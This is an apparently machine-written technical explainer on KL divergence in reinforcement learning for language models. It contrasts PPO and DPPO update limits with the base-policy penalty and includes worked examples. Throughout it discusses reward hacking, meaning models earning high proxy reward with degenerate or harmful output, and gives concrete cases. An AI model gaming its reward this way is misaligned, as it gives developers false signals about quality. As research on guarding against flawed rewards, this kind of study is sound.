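# KL penalties for stable training and KL penalties for safety: how the two are confused

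## Two uses of KL divergence in one training run

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one probability distribution differs from another. Developers use it for two purposes when they train language models by reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring responses more probable. The first is to keep learning stable by limiting the size of each update, so that the model stays close to the recent version of itself that produced the current training data. The second is to limit how far the model moves in total from the fixed model where training began, because the score is usually imperfect and a model that has moved far enough may earn a high score for poor work.

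*Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes unstable optimization and exploitation of the reward as separate problems, which existing methods address with separate mechanisms. Both mechanisms are part of the same training objective, and both limit how far the model in training may differ from another model, so it is easy to lose track of which other model each one uses.

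### One step of training

Given a prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Drawing tokens one after another produces a response, so the model defines a probability distribution over responses to the prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call such a distribution a policy. Here, "the policy", written π, is the model being trained. The base policy, π₀, which papers often call the reference model, is the fixed model from which training starts. Developers have usually already fine-tuned it to follow instructions.

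Training repeats a short loop. First, the current policy generates a batch of responses. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek reports generating 8,192 responses per round, with 16 for each question. The version of the policy that generated the batch is called the sampling policy, π_old. A reward function then scores each response.

The training program next converts scores into advantages, which measure how much better or worse a response did than the policy usually does. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), subtracts the average score of the 16 responses to a question from each response's score, then divides by the scores' standard deviation. If 4 responses are correct and earn 1 while the other 12 earn 0, each correct response has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The optimizer then adjusts the model's parameters to make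 responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. The loop then repeats, with a copy of the updated policy as the new sampling policy.

Generating text is slow, so developers often make several updates on one batch. DeepSeek split its 8,192 responses into 16 portions and made one update on each. By the last portion, the policy had already changed 15 times since the sampling policy wrote the responses. The advantages describe responses that the sampling policy tended to write, so they become a worse guide as the policy moves away from it, which can make training unstable. An update limit is anything that restricts this movement. The best-known limits are based on a mathematical bound on how much an update can be trusted to improve the policy.

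### What the reward measures

The scores come from one of two sources, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) contrasts by example. If the prompt asks for an explanation of opportunity cost, no program can check whether the response is clear and helpful. Developers therefore train a reward model, a neural network that learns from comparisons between responses to predict which one people would prefer. Its output is a learned reward, and training against it is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the prompt asks for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the final answer, compare it with 77 and return 1 or 0 as a verifiable reward. Unit tests do the same for programming tasks.

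Both scores are proxy rewards, meaning measurable quantities that stand in for what the developers want. DeepSeek trained its reward model for helpfulness on 66,000 pairs of responses, with preferences supplied by another of its language models, so the learned reward estimated judgments that were themselves estimates. A verifiable reward is a much closer proxy, but it still covers only what the program checks, so a response whose final number matches earns full marks regardless of how it reached that number.

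Optimizing hard for a proxy tends to make it diverge from the true goal. This is called overoptimization, or the Goodhart effect, after the economist's law that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. Lambert distinguishes it from ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones. An overoptimized model gets better at earning the score, even on new prompts, but the score doesn't fully capture the true goal. For example, the model may write long, confident responses that are no more helpful than short ones, or repeat rare tokens that the reward model happens to score highly. Earning a high proxy reward without doing what the reward was supposed to measure is called reward hacking.

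DeepSeek kept neural reward models out of its training on mathematics, code and logic because it had seen them lead to reward hacking in large runs. For the same reason, it limited learned rewards for helpfulness and safety to the final 400 of the 1,700 steps in R1's last training stage.

### Measuring the distance between two policies

KL(P‖Q) is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x drawn from P. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. The value is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise.

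Take a prompt with only two possible responses, a plain answer and a flattering one. The base policy gives the plain answer 99% of the time and the flattering one 1% of the time. After some training, the policy gives each half the time. Then

KL(π‖π₀) = 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.01) ≈ −0.34 + 1.96 ≈ 1.61 nats.

With the two models exchanged, the result is different:

KL(π₀‖π) = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.5) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.5) ≈ 0.68 − 0.04 ≈ 0.64 nats.

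KL divergence is not symmetric, so it is not strictly a distance, although people who train models often call it one. The two directions differ because each averages over a different policy's outputs. Flattery has risen from 1% of responses to 50%. KL(π‖π₀) gives that change a weight of one half, because the trained policy now flatters half the time, while KL(π₀‖π) uses the base policy's rate and gives it a weight of one hundredth. As Lambert notes, KL(π‖π₀) produces a large penalty where the trained model puts substantial probability on something the base policy would rarely have written.

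Suppose the sampling policy, from one round earlier, flattered 48% of the time. The current policy's KL divergence from the sampling policy is then about 0.0008 nats, in either order. Its KL divergence from the base policy is about 2,000 times as large. This larger divergence, built up over the whole run, is the total drift.

Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, state that the KL divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses equals the expected sum of the token-level divergences, over responses sampled from the first model. If the policy's divergence from the base policy averages 0.01 nats per token, it adds up to 10 nats over a 1,000-token response. A response whose log ratio is 10 nats is about 22,000 times as probable under the policy as under the base policy. DeepSeek at first allowed responses of up to 32,768 tokens,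 and the same average would add up to about 328 nats at that length. A reported KL figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether it is per token or per response.

### The training objective

We can now write the full objective in three lines, where y is a response, A(y) is its advantage, and δ is a small positive number.

```
maximize     average of [ π(y)/π_old(y) · A(y) ]    reward term; π_old wrote the responses y
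             − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)                       base-policy penalty
subject to   KL(π_old ‖ π) ≤ δ                      update limit
```

He and colleagues write RLHF with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, in essentially this form. The ratio in the reward term corrects for the responses having come from the sampling policy, so a response that the policy would now write twice as often counts double. The two KL terms involve different models and take their arguments in different orders. The policy comes first in the penalty, while the sampling policy comes first in the update limit.

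PPO and GRPO approximate the constraint on the last line by clipping. The algorithm computes the ratio π/π_old for each token and sets a band from 1 − ε to 1 + ε, which is 0.8 to 1.2 for the common choice ε = 0.2. Once a token's ratio has passed the edge of the band in the direction that its advantage favors, the token stops contributing to the update. Clipping is looser than the constraint it replaces. Rane, Tyagi and Manry (2026) stress in *OR Else* that it puts no hard bound on the KL divergence or on cumulative drift.

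The base-policy penalty may be applied in either of two places. PPO-based training usually subtracts it from the reward before computing advantages. The version that Rane and colleagues describe adds the reward model's score at the last token of the response and subtracts a penalty at every token. The penalty is β times the log ratio of the token's probability under the model that generated it to its probability under the base policy. If those probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01, the log ratio is about 3.9, so at β = 0.04 the token's reward falls by about 0.16 points. GRPO leaves the reward unchanged and adds the penalty directly to the loss, the quantity that the optimizer minimizes.

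A KL penalty placed in the loss may not have the gradient that the written objective implies. Tang and Munos showed that differentiating the KL estimate used in GRPO gives, on average at each token, the gradient of KL(π₀‖π), the reverse of the divergence in the written objective. The penalty still pulls the policy toward the base policy, but combined with a reward it leads to a different final policy. If the program differentiates the plain log ratio instead, the average gradient is zero and the penalty has no effect. A nonzero β in a configuration file is therefore not enough to establish that the run applied the penalty its developers intended.

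The coefficient β sets the reward penalty for each nat of divergence from the base policy, so a smaller β allows more departure from it. A response 10 nats from the base policy loses 0.4 points of reward at β = 0.04 and 0.01 points at β = 0.001. DeepSeek used the larger value in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the paper that introduced GRPO, and the smaller value for R1.

*DeepSeekMath* also states both rationales. It describes ε as a parameter "for stabilizing training" and the per-token KL penalty as the standard way "to mitigate over-optimization of the reward model". But the penalty already had more than one purpose in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), which did much to establish it for language models. That paper used it to keep the policy within the range where the reward model is valid, to keep the outputs varied and, in a task on writing style, to keep the text coherent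 and on topic, because the human raters judged only the style.

The table sets the two devices next to each other.

| | Update limit | Base-policy penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Model it refers to | Sampling policy, π_old | Base policy, π₀ |
| Does that model move? | Yes; a new copy of the policy replaces it for each batch | No, in the standard form |
| Quantity it limits | Change since the current batch | Total drift since the start of training |
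| Failure it should prevent | Unstable learning: large updates on data that no longer fit the policy, in the worst case collapse of the model | Reward hacking: high proxy reward without the behavior that developers want |
| Cost of leaving it out | Advantages may mislead the later updates on a batch | Nothing in the objective charges for moving to responses where the proxy reward is wrong |

The entries for the base-policy penalty describe its purpose, but even in theory the penalty has a limit. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty restricts how far the policy may move but "does not repair the proxy itself". The reference model can also change during training. In the 10,400-step run that produced R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, DeepSeek replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps. After each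 reset, the penalty measures distance from a model that training has already changed, and the objective no longer includes total drift from π₀.

When developers lower β, reset the reference model or drop the KL penalty, they often do so to make training steadier or to let the model learn more. These changes also alter whatever protection the penalty gave against a flawed reward, so a penalty set for stable learning may not guard against reward hacking.

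## How trust regions and clipping keep each update reliable

The advantages in a batch become misleading as the policy moves away from the sampling policy. Suppose an answer has two places where the model can put a worked example, and the reward is 1 if the answer contains exactly one. The sampling policy puts an example in each place 10% of the time, independently, so its average reward is 0.18. In the batch, adding an example usually raises the reward, because the other place is usually empty.

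An optimizer working from these data would estimate that raising both probabilities to 20% adds 0.16 to the average reward, close to the true gain of 0.14. For a rise to 90%, it would estimate a gain of 1.28, which is impossible because no reward exceeds 1. The true gain is zero, because most answers now contain two examples. The estimate considers each choice separately and assumes that the rest of the answer still comes from the sampling policy, so it is close only when the change is small.

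### The improvement bound

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, derived a limit on how wrong such an estimate can be. In their terms, a policy chooses an action in each state. For a language model, the action is the next token and the state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. Their bound is

```
η(π)  ≥  L(π)  −  C · max over states of KL(π_old ‖ π)

where  C = 4 · A_max · γ / (1 − γ)²
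```

- η(π) is the average total reward that the new policy would actually earn.
- L(π) is the estimate of η(π) from old data. It accounts for the new policy's different choices in each state, but it keeps the sampling policy's mix of states.
- The KL term compares the two policies' next-action probabilities in the state where they differ most.
- A_max is the largest advantage, positive or negative, of any action in any state.
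- γ is the discount factor, slightly below 1, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. Roughly 1/(1 − γ) future steps matter. The square reflects the way errors compound, since an early change alters the later states and the policies may differ again in each of them.

When the new policy equals the sampling policy, the KL term is zero and the two sides of the inequality are equal. If the optimizer finds a policy that raises the right-hand side, the true average reward must rise by at least as much, so repeating this step never makes the policy worse. The proof assumes exact advantages, but real training estimates them from a limited number of responses.

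The order of the two policies inside the KL term does not affect the guarantee. Schulman and colleagues first proved the bound with total variation (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. It measures how much probability has moved, on a scale from 0 to 1. KL divergence in either direction puts an upper limit on TV, so, as *Group Adaptive Clipping Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, KL(π‖π_old) gives the same guarantee as KL(π_old‖π). The direction of a KL term is therefore a poor clue to its purpose. A KL term that limits updates can be identified by its reference model, which is the sampling policy.

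### From the bound to TRPO

Using the bound directly would make training extremely slow. With A_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, C is 39,600, so a KL divergence of only 0.0001 nats in a single state would subtract almost 4 from the guaranteed reward. Schulman and colleagues therefore replaced the penalty with a constraint in their practical algorithm, Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO):

```
maximize     L(π)
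subject to   average over states of KL(π_old ‖ π) ≤ δ
```

The trust region is the set of policies that satisfy the constraint. Developers choose its size, δ, which can be much larger than the theory would allow. TRPO also uses the average divergence over the visited states, because enforcing a separate constraint in every state is impractical. In the experiments, constraining the average worked about as well as constraining the maximum.

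With these changes, an update is no longer guaranteed to improve performance. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) shows that an update within an average-KL limit of δ could lower performance by at most an amount that depends on δ.

### PPO's clipped objective

TRPO needs information about the curvature of the constraint, which makes it complicated and expensive for large networks. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, looked for a method that would work with ordinary gradient steps. For each sampled action, let r be the ratio π/π_old and A the advantage. PPO maximizes the average of

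```
min( r · A ,  clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )
```

The clip function replaces any probability ratio outside the band with the nearest endpoint. With ε = 0.2, the band runs from 0.8 to 1.2. A ratio can fall above or below it, and the advantage can be positive or negative, so there are four cases.

| Advantage | Ratio | Objective | Effect on this action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.5 | min(1.5, 1.2) = 1.2 | No gradient: a good action is already much more probable |
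| +1 | 0.5 | min(0.5, 0.8) = 0.5 | Gradient raises the probability: a good action has become too rare |
| −1 | 0.5 | min(−0.5, −0.8) = −0.8 | No gradient: a bad action is already much less probable |
| −1 | 1.5 | min(−1.5, −1.2) = −1.5 | Gradient lowers the probability: a bad action has become too common |

While the probability ratio is inside the clipping range, the gradient is the same as without clipping. If the ratio has left the range in the direction that lowers the objective, the minimum selects the unclipped term, so the gradient can still push the ratio back.

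The 2017 paper also describes an alternative that subtracts λ·KL(π_old‖π) from the objective and adjusts λ after each round to keep the divergence near a target chosen by the developer. If the target is 0.01 nats, for example, the program halves λ when the measured divergence is below about 0.0067 (the target divided by 1.5) and doubles λ when it is above 0.015 (1.5 times the target). The paper calls this coefficient β, but it is unrelated to the base policy. The penalty measures divergence from the sampling policy, so it limits each update, although developers later used a similar controller for the base-policy penalty.

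Schulman and colleagues compared these options on seven simulated robotics tasks, with three runs each. They scaled the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 averaged 0.82, the best adaptive penalty 0.74 and the best fixed penalty 0.72. Removing the limit made a far bigger difference than switching from one type to another, and the average fell to −0.39, largely because one task went very badly.

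### Why clipping is not a bound

Clipping "removes the incentive" to move the ratio outside the band, in the 2017 paper's words, but doesn't stop the ratio from going there. If the sampling and training programs agree exactly, every ratio is 1 at the first update on a new batch. Clipping then has no effect, and one large step can move many ratios outside the band. Even after an action stops contributing its own gradient, its probability can keep changing because all actions share the network's parameters. Rane and colleagues list other causes, including later portions of the batch, additional loss terms and advantages that change sign.

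PPO also checks only the actions that the old policy sampled. Suppose three tokens have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the first is sampled. If an update leaves the first at 0.5, lowers the second to one in a billion and raises the third to make up the difference, the sampled token's ratio is exactly 1, but KL(π_old‖π) is about 5.7 nats. This divergence grows without limit as the second probability approaches zero. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) argues more generally that PPO bounds neither the ratio nor the KL divergence. *You May Not Need Ratio Clipping in PPO* (2022) replies that the guarantee depends on TV, which is bounded if the ratios are, but this defense works only if something keeps the ratios bounded.

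In practice, much of the restraint on each update may come from the learning rate. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021) removed clipping and tuned the other settings on eight simulated robotics tasks. With a small learning rate, the KL divergence between successive policies stayed low on all eight.

*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) proved that a KL penalty toward the sampling policy gives exactly the same gradient as clipping if each sample has its own coefficient. This coefficient jumps at the edge of the clipping band, where the penalty begins to cancel the reward term. A training run that uses clipping can therefore have an implicit KL penalty even if its settings include none, but this penalty is toward the sampling policy, not the base policy.

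### Ratios are a poor measure for language models

A language model chooses among a very large number of tokens, most of them very improbable at any given point. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, argue that probability ratios are a bad measure of change in this setting. They compare two tokens:

| | Rare token | Common token |
|---|---|---|
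| Probability before and after | 0.0001 → 0.01 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| Ratio | 100 | 0.808 |
| PPO with ε = 0.2 | Clips a further increase | Does not clip |
| Probability moved | 0.0099 | 0.19 |

The common token loses about 19 times as much probability as the rare one gains, yet PPO restrains only the rare one. Rare tokens aren't a negligible part of the data. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that 7.8% of the tokens in a sample from one Qwen model had a probability of 0.01 or less.

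The tokens that clipping affects most can matter for reasoning. Qi and colleagues found that these tokens included many numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "Wait", "Since" and "Thus". When the researchers stopped clipping tokens with a probability below 0.1, a small model learned considerably faster.

Their replacement, Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO), keeps PPO's one-sided logic but measures how much the token probabilities have changed. Calculating the full divergence over the vocabulary would take too much memory, so the simplest version groups every token except the sampled one into a single alternative. TV is then the absolute change in the sampled token's probability. If that change exceeds a threshold and the update would increase it further, DPPO removes the token's gradient. A threshold of 0.15 stops the common token above from falling further, but a threshold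 of 0.2, which Qi and colleagues used in most of their large experiments, does not. A version that uses KL divergence with a threshold of 0.05 also stops it, because the divergence is about 0.18 nats. Both versions let the rare token change.

### The bound for long responses

TRPO's bound doesn't apply directly to language models, because developers usually score a whole response without discounting. That makes γ equal to 1 and C infinite. Qi and colleagues derived a version for responses of at most T tokens:

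```
true gain  ≥  estimated gain  −  2 · R_max · T · (T − 1) · D²
```

R_max is the largest absolute reward, and D is the largest TV between the two policies at any token. In the case with two possible worked examples, T is 2 and R_max is 1. Raising both probabilities from 10% to 20% makes D 0.1. The estimated gain is then 0.16 and the error term is 0.04, so the bound guarantees a gain of at least 0.12. The true gain is 0.14. If both probabilities rise to 90% instead, the error term is 2.56, twice the estimated gain, so the bound doesn't guarantee any gain.

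The error term grows with the square of the response length, so it becomes very large for reasoning models. Li, Liu and colleagues calculate in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that with 4,096 tokens and a maximum KL divergence of 0.0001 nats per token, the error could be as large as 1,677, although the reward never exceeds 1. Their tighter bounds reduce this to 8.2, or 4.1 with a separate measurement of TV, if the divergence over the whole response is only 0.01 nats. Both are still too large to guarantee any improvement. By their formula, the 8.2 would fall below 1 only if the maximum KL divergence per token were about 0.0000015 nats. The theory explains why each update should be limited by its divergence, but for responses this long it can rarely guarantee that a particular update is an improvement.

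All the bounds that Li and colleagues derive depend in some way on the token where the policies differ most. Removing that token's gradient does not make the policies more similar, so Li and colleagues exclude the whole response from the update if the policies differ by more than a threshold at any of its tokens.

### When the sampling policy is not quite the old policy

Training systems usually generate responses with one program, the inference engine, and compute gradients with another, the training engine. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the two load the same parameters but use different numerical methods and precision, so they give the same token different probabilities. Because of this training-inference mismatch, the policy being trained differs from the one that generated the data even before the first update.

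The average difference is small, but *Diagnosing Training Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports differences in probability as large as 1.0 for a few extreme tokens. One cause is routing in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of their many subnetworks. A tiny numerical difference can change which ones are used. If a token's probability is 0.001 in the inference engine and 0.9 in the training engine, its ratio is 900 without any learning. If the advantage is also negative, clipping does not apply (the last case in the PPO table), so numerical noise produces a huge gradient. Li and colleagues identify this as a weakness of PPO.

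Researchers disagree about whether the mismatch stays constant during training. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates the lag between policy versions, which grows with each update, from the numerical discrepancy, which stays roughly constant. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the mismatch as an optimization failure that develops during training, and proposes lowering the learning rate when responses suddenly become longer. Experiments by Qi and colleagues favor the second view for runs that are becoming unstable, because the difference between the engines grew before those runs collapsed, even when both had identical parameters.

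Their main test used 1,460 mathematics problems that the initial model could already solve at least sometimes, so a stable method should eventually approach a perfect score. DPPO nearly reached one, while methods without an update limit collapsed despite a very low learning rate. This suggests that the reassuring result from simulated robots does not carry over. A PPO variant that measured change from old probabilities recalculated by the training engine also collapsed, as did DPPO when it was modified to do the same. The limit has to be based on the probabilities that the inference engine used. This also avoids recalculating them, which Qi and colleagues estimate takes up about 25% of training.

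Very few updates caused the instability. To stabilize training, it was enough to block updates that lowered a token's probability in a below-average response after that probability had already fallen by at least 0.5. At most 0.5% of updates involved a fall that large. Truncating large ratios, a common correction for the mismatch, made the runs collapse sooner.

In larger experiments, Qi and colleagues trained several Qwen models on about 13,000 mathematics problems and tested them on AIME24, the 2024 edition of a difficult American high-school competition, with 32 attempts per problem. DPPO learned faster and scored higher than GRPO and a method without an update limit. On a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, DPPO without router replay also beat versions of those two methods that used it. Router replay makes the training engine use the same subnetworks as the inference engine.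 The training framework verl now provides scripts for both versions of DPPO, as described in its *Divergence Proximal Policy Optimization (DPPO)* (2026).

### Smoother limits

DPPO switches a token's gradient off abruptly at the threshold and does nothing to bring the policy back. Yao and colleagues, a team that includes several of DPPO's developers, replaced the switch with a quadratic penalty in Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization (DRPO). If an update moves a token's probability further from its old value, DRPO multiplies the gradient by

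```
1 − |π − π_old| / δ
```

The gradient shrinks to zero as the change approaches δ and reverses beyond it. DRPO matched or beat the best alternative in all six experimental settings. Training with no update limit lost accuracy in three of them but did well in some others, so a limit may not be necessary in every run.

It is less clear why DRPO works. The experiments used δ = 12.5, but a probability can't change by more than 1. If δ is on the same scale in the experiments as in the formula, the multiplier never falls below 0.92 and the gradient never reverses.

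Rane and colleagues also tried a smoother limit, PPO-OR, which gives each token a target change in log probability and gradually reduces the token's gradient to zero as the change approaches that target. With a 1-billion-parameter model and three runs per method, PPO-OR had an average reward-model score of 0.500, compared with 0.195 for PPO. The same change to GRPO did not raise the score, which was 0.457 with the change and 0.488 without it, and it did not consistently reduce movement away from the sampling policy.

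### What the guarantee covers

In the improvement bound, η is the average of whatever reward the program optimizes, so if that reward is a proxy, the guarantee applies only to the proxy. Suppose readers in the earlier example prefer answers with no worked examples. The update from 10% to 20% still raises the reward by 0.14, as the bound allows, but the share of answers that readers prefer falls from 81% to 64%. The calculation doesn't include what readers want or the base policy. Because the program replaces the sampling policy after every batch, small updates can add up to a large change from the base policy.

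A better update limit should therefore make progress on the proxy steadier even when the proxy is flawed. Qi and colleagues saw this when they trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model against a learned reward model. After 150 steps, the learned reward reached 51.32 with DPPO and 36.70 with GRPO. With DPPO, it rose to 70.27 after 450 steps. At step 150, the DPPO model also did better on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate benchmark in which a language model judges the responses. Its length-adjusted win rate was 80.90%, compared with 77.05% for GRPO and 59.39% for the initial model.

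Later versions of the DPPO model earned a higher learned reward but did worse on AlpacaEval, an outside benchmark. The researchers describe this as "indicating reward hacking", so they reported the model from step 150 instead. DPPO's update limit did not prevent the reward hacking, though this doesn't show that DPPO is more prone to it than GRPO.

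## The case that a penalty toward the base policy guards against a flawed reward

DPPO's update limit did not stop reward hacking. A penalty toward the base policy might, because developers usually write or train a proxy reward while looking at ordinary outputs, many of them from the base policy. They are therefore likely to notice errors that affect those outputs. The serious errors that remain should mostly concern outputs that the base policy rarely produces, and a policy that stays close to the base policy will rarely produce them either.

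Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that if a very bad outcome is unlikely under the base policy, the KL penalty keeps it very unlikely. But they dispute whether this is reassuring with the base policies that developers actually use.

### From melodies to language models

The method is older than large language models. *Sequence Tutor* (Jaques, Gu and colleagues, 2016) trained a small neural network on 30,000 songs to predict the next note, then used reinforcement learning to make its melodies follow rules of music theory, such as staying in key and not repeating a note too often. These rules were an incomplete measure of a good melody, so the paper also penalized divergence from a fixed copy of the original network. It maximized the average reward divided by a constant c, minus KL(π‖π₀), which has the same solution as a base-policy penalty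 with β = c.

Jaques and colleagues also distinguished this penalty from the kind that limits updates. One of the algorithms they adapted originally used the previous iteration's policy as its reference, which made each update conservative, much as TRPO does. They used the pretrained network instead, to preserve what it had learned from real songs.

The share of notes in excessively repeated passages fell from 63% to almost zero, and listeners found the new melodies significantly more pleasing than the original network's. A network trained on the rules alone ended up producing notes that were about as probable under the original model as random choices among the 38 options. The experiment shows that the penalty kept the music closer to real songs. But listeners did not rate the melodies from the network trained on the rules alone, so it doesn't show how much this improved the music.

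*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2019) provides later evidence from chatbots trained on 14,232 recorded exchanges with people. The reward counted signs that users were enjoying themselves, such as positive sentiment, laughter and longer conversations, and added a bonus for asking questions. Without a penalty, the model asked a question in every turn and always used the maximum of 30 tokens, producing phrases such as "where did you say to me?" With the penalty, it wrote more plausible sentences and became more polite and cheerful. On seven-point scales, people gave the unpenalized model 1.87 for quality and 2.36 for fluency. Three penalized versions scored 2.33 to 2.60 for quality and 3.24 to 3.73 for fluency.

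The penalized chatbots drew more positive reactions than the pretrained model, but people did not rate their quality any higher. The researchers attributed this to the rewards, which left out much of what makes a good conversation. The penalty prevented a decline, but the rewards were still a weak proxy for quality. The penalty probably also stabilized training. The models learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they tended to overestimate the value of responses they had never tried, and Jaques and colleagues credit the penalty with preventing the resulting instability. The comparison doesn't separate this benefit from protection against a flawed reward.

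*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* took the penalty from these two papers and applied it to GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters. The OpenAI researchers used it partly to keep the policy where the reward model is valid. They first trained the reward model on human comparisons of texts that the base policy had written. If the policy starts to write very different texts, the reward model has to score texts unlike any in its training data. Another remedy, which the researchers used in some runs, is to collect new comparisons as the policy changes and retrain the reward model.

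They also trained a policy without the penalty to continue excerpts from novels. The reward came from a classifier that had learned to recognize positive Amazon reviews. For three unrelated excerpts, the policy produced the same line: "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Its average score was about 8, which means that the classifier gave the text a 99.97% probability of being positive.

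Adding a bonus for varied output did not help. The policy wrote slightly different gibberish, often including "Love this ride instantly", and scored just as highly. This result helps to identify which part of the penalty does the work, since the penalty has two parts:

```
−KL(π ‖ π₀)  =  average of log π₀(y)  +  entropy of π
```

Entropy measures how varied the policy's responses are. The other term is higher when the policy writes text to which the base policy assigns high probability. The bonus rewarded only entropy, and that variety was not enough to prevent gibberish. The policy also needed to be rewarded for writing text that was likely under the base policy.

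### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the penalized objective is

```
J(π)  =  Σ π(y) · r(y)  −  β · Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )
```

where r(y) is the proxy reward of response y. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard derivation of the policy that maximizes it. The probabilities must add up to 1, so the derivation introduces a Lagrange multiplier λ for that condition and sets the derivative with respect to each π(y) to zero:

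```
r(y)  −  β · ( log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) + 1 )  +  λ  =  0
```

Solving for π(y) gives

```
π*(y)  =  π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β ) / Z        where  Z = Σ π₀(y) · exp( r(y)/β )
```

The best policy multiplies each base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Two responses with the same reward keep the relative odds they had under the base policy. If one response scores 1 point more than another, its odds relative to the other rise by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 at β = 1 and 22,000 at β = 0.1. A response that the base policy cannot produce keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

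Training only approaches this policy. On the sentiment task, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* found a significant gap between the trained policy and the optimum after 2 million sampled continuations, although further training largely closed it.

The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, which combines a prior belief with evidence. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, argues that alignment can be seen as Bayesian inference, with the pretrained model as the prior and information about human preferences as the evidence. In the formula, π₀ is the prior, exp(r/β) measures how strongly the evidence favors each response, and π* is the updated belief, or posterior. Substituting π* into the objective makes the connection explicit:

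```
J(π)  =  β · log Z  −  β · KL(π ‖ π*)
```

The first term is the same for every policy, so maximizing the objective brings the policy as close as possible to the posterior. On this view, the penalty is part of the definition of the goal. If developers remove it, the ideal policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even when many others are nearly as good. Korbak therefore treats RLHF as a special case of distribution matching, in which developers specify a whole distribution of responses and train the model to reproduce it.

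This view also gives β a meaning unrelated to stable learning. Halving β squares the factor exp(r/β), which is equivalent to counting the same evidence twice. That makes sense if developers have good reason to trust the reward more, but it also counts the reward's errors twice.

### A flawed reward with three responses

Suppose there are three possible responses to a prompt. An ordinary response has a base probability of 0.90, a proxy reward of 0 and a true value of 0. A good one has a base probability of 0.099, and both its proxy reward and its true value are 1. The last response exploits the reward: its base probability is only 0.001 and its proxy reward is 3, but its true value is −5. The formula gives these optimal policies:

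| β | Ordinary | Good | Exploiting | Average proxy reward | Average true value | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 90.0% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0 |
| 1 | 75.7% | 22.6% | 1.7% | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 44.2% | 35.9% | 19.8% | 0.95 | −0.63 | 1.20 |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 2.92 | −4.78 | 6.55 |

At β = 1, the good response's probability is multiplied by 2.7 before rescaling, and the exploiting response's by 20. The exploit is so rare under the base policy that the larger factor does little harm, and the true value rises. At β = 0.25, the factors are about 55 and 163,000, so the exploit's higher reward outweighs its low base probability.

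The penalty does this without any information about which response is the exploit. It discourages every rare response equally, which helps when the proxy is right about common responses and wrong about rare ones. But the proxy reward keeps rising down the table, so developers can't tell from it when β has become too small. The true value is highest at β ≈ 1.2, where it is about 0.15, and below β ≈ 0.78 the trained policy is worse than the base policy. To find these values of β, developers would need a measure of quality other than the proxy reward.

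### What a KL budget guarantees

A more general guarantee doesn't depend on the rewards at all. Suppose the policy is at most K nats from the base policy, and consider any event, such as a response that contains a particular exploit. Let p be its probability under the base policy and s its probability under the trained policy. Sorting all responses into those with the event and those without it can't increase the KL divergence, so

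```
K  ≥  s · ln( s/p )  +  (1 − s) · ln( (1 − s)/(1 − p) )
```

The right-hand side equals s·ln(1/p), plus a term that is never negative, minus the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability s. That entropy is at most ln 2. Therefore

```
s  ≤  (K + ln 2) / ln(1/p)
```

For an event with a base probability of one in a million, ln(1/p) is about 13.8. The table also gives the exact maximum, found by solving the first inequality numerically.

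| KL budget (nats) | Simple bound on the new probability | Exact maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.7% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 12% | 9.5% |
| 10 | 77% | 76% |

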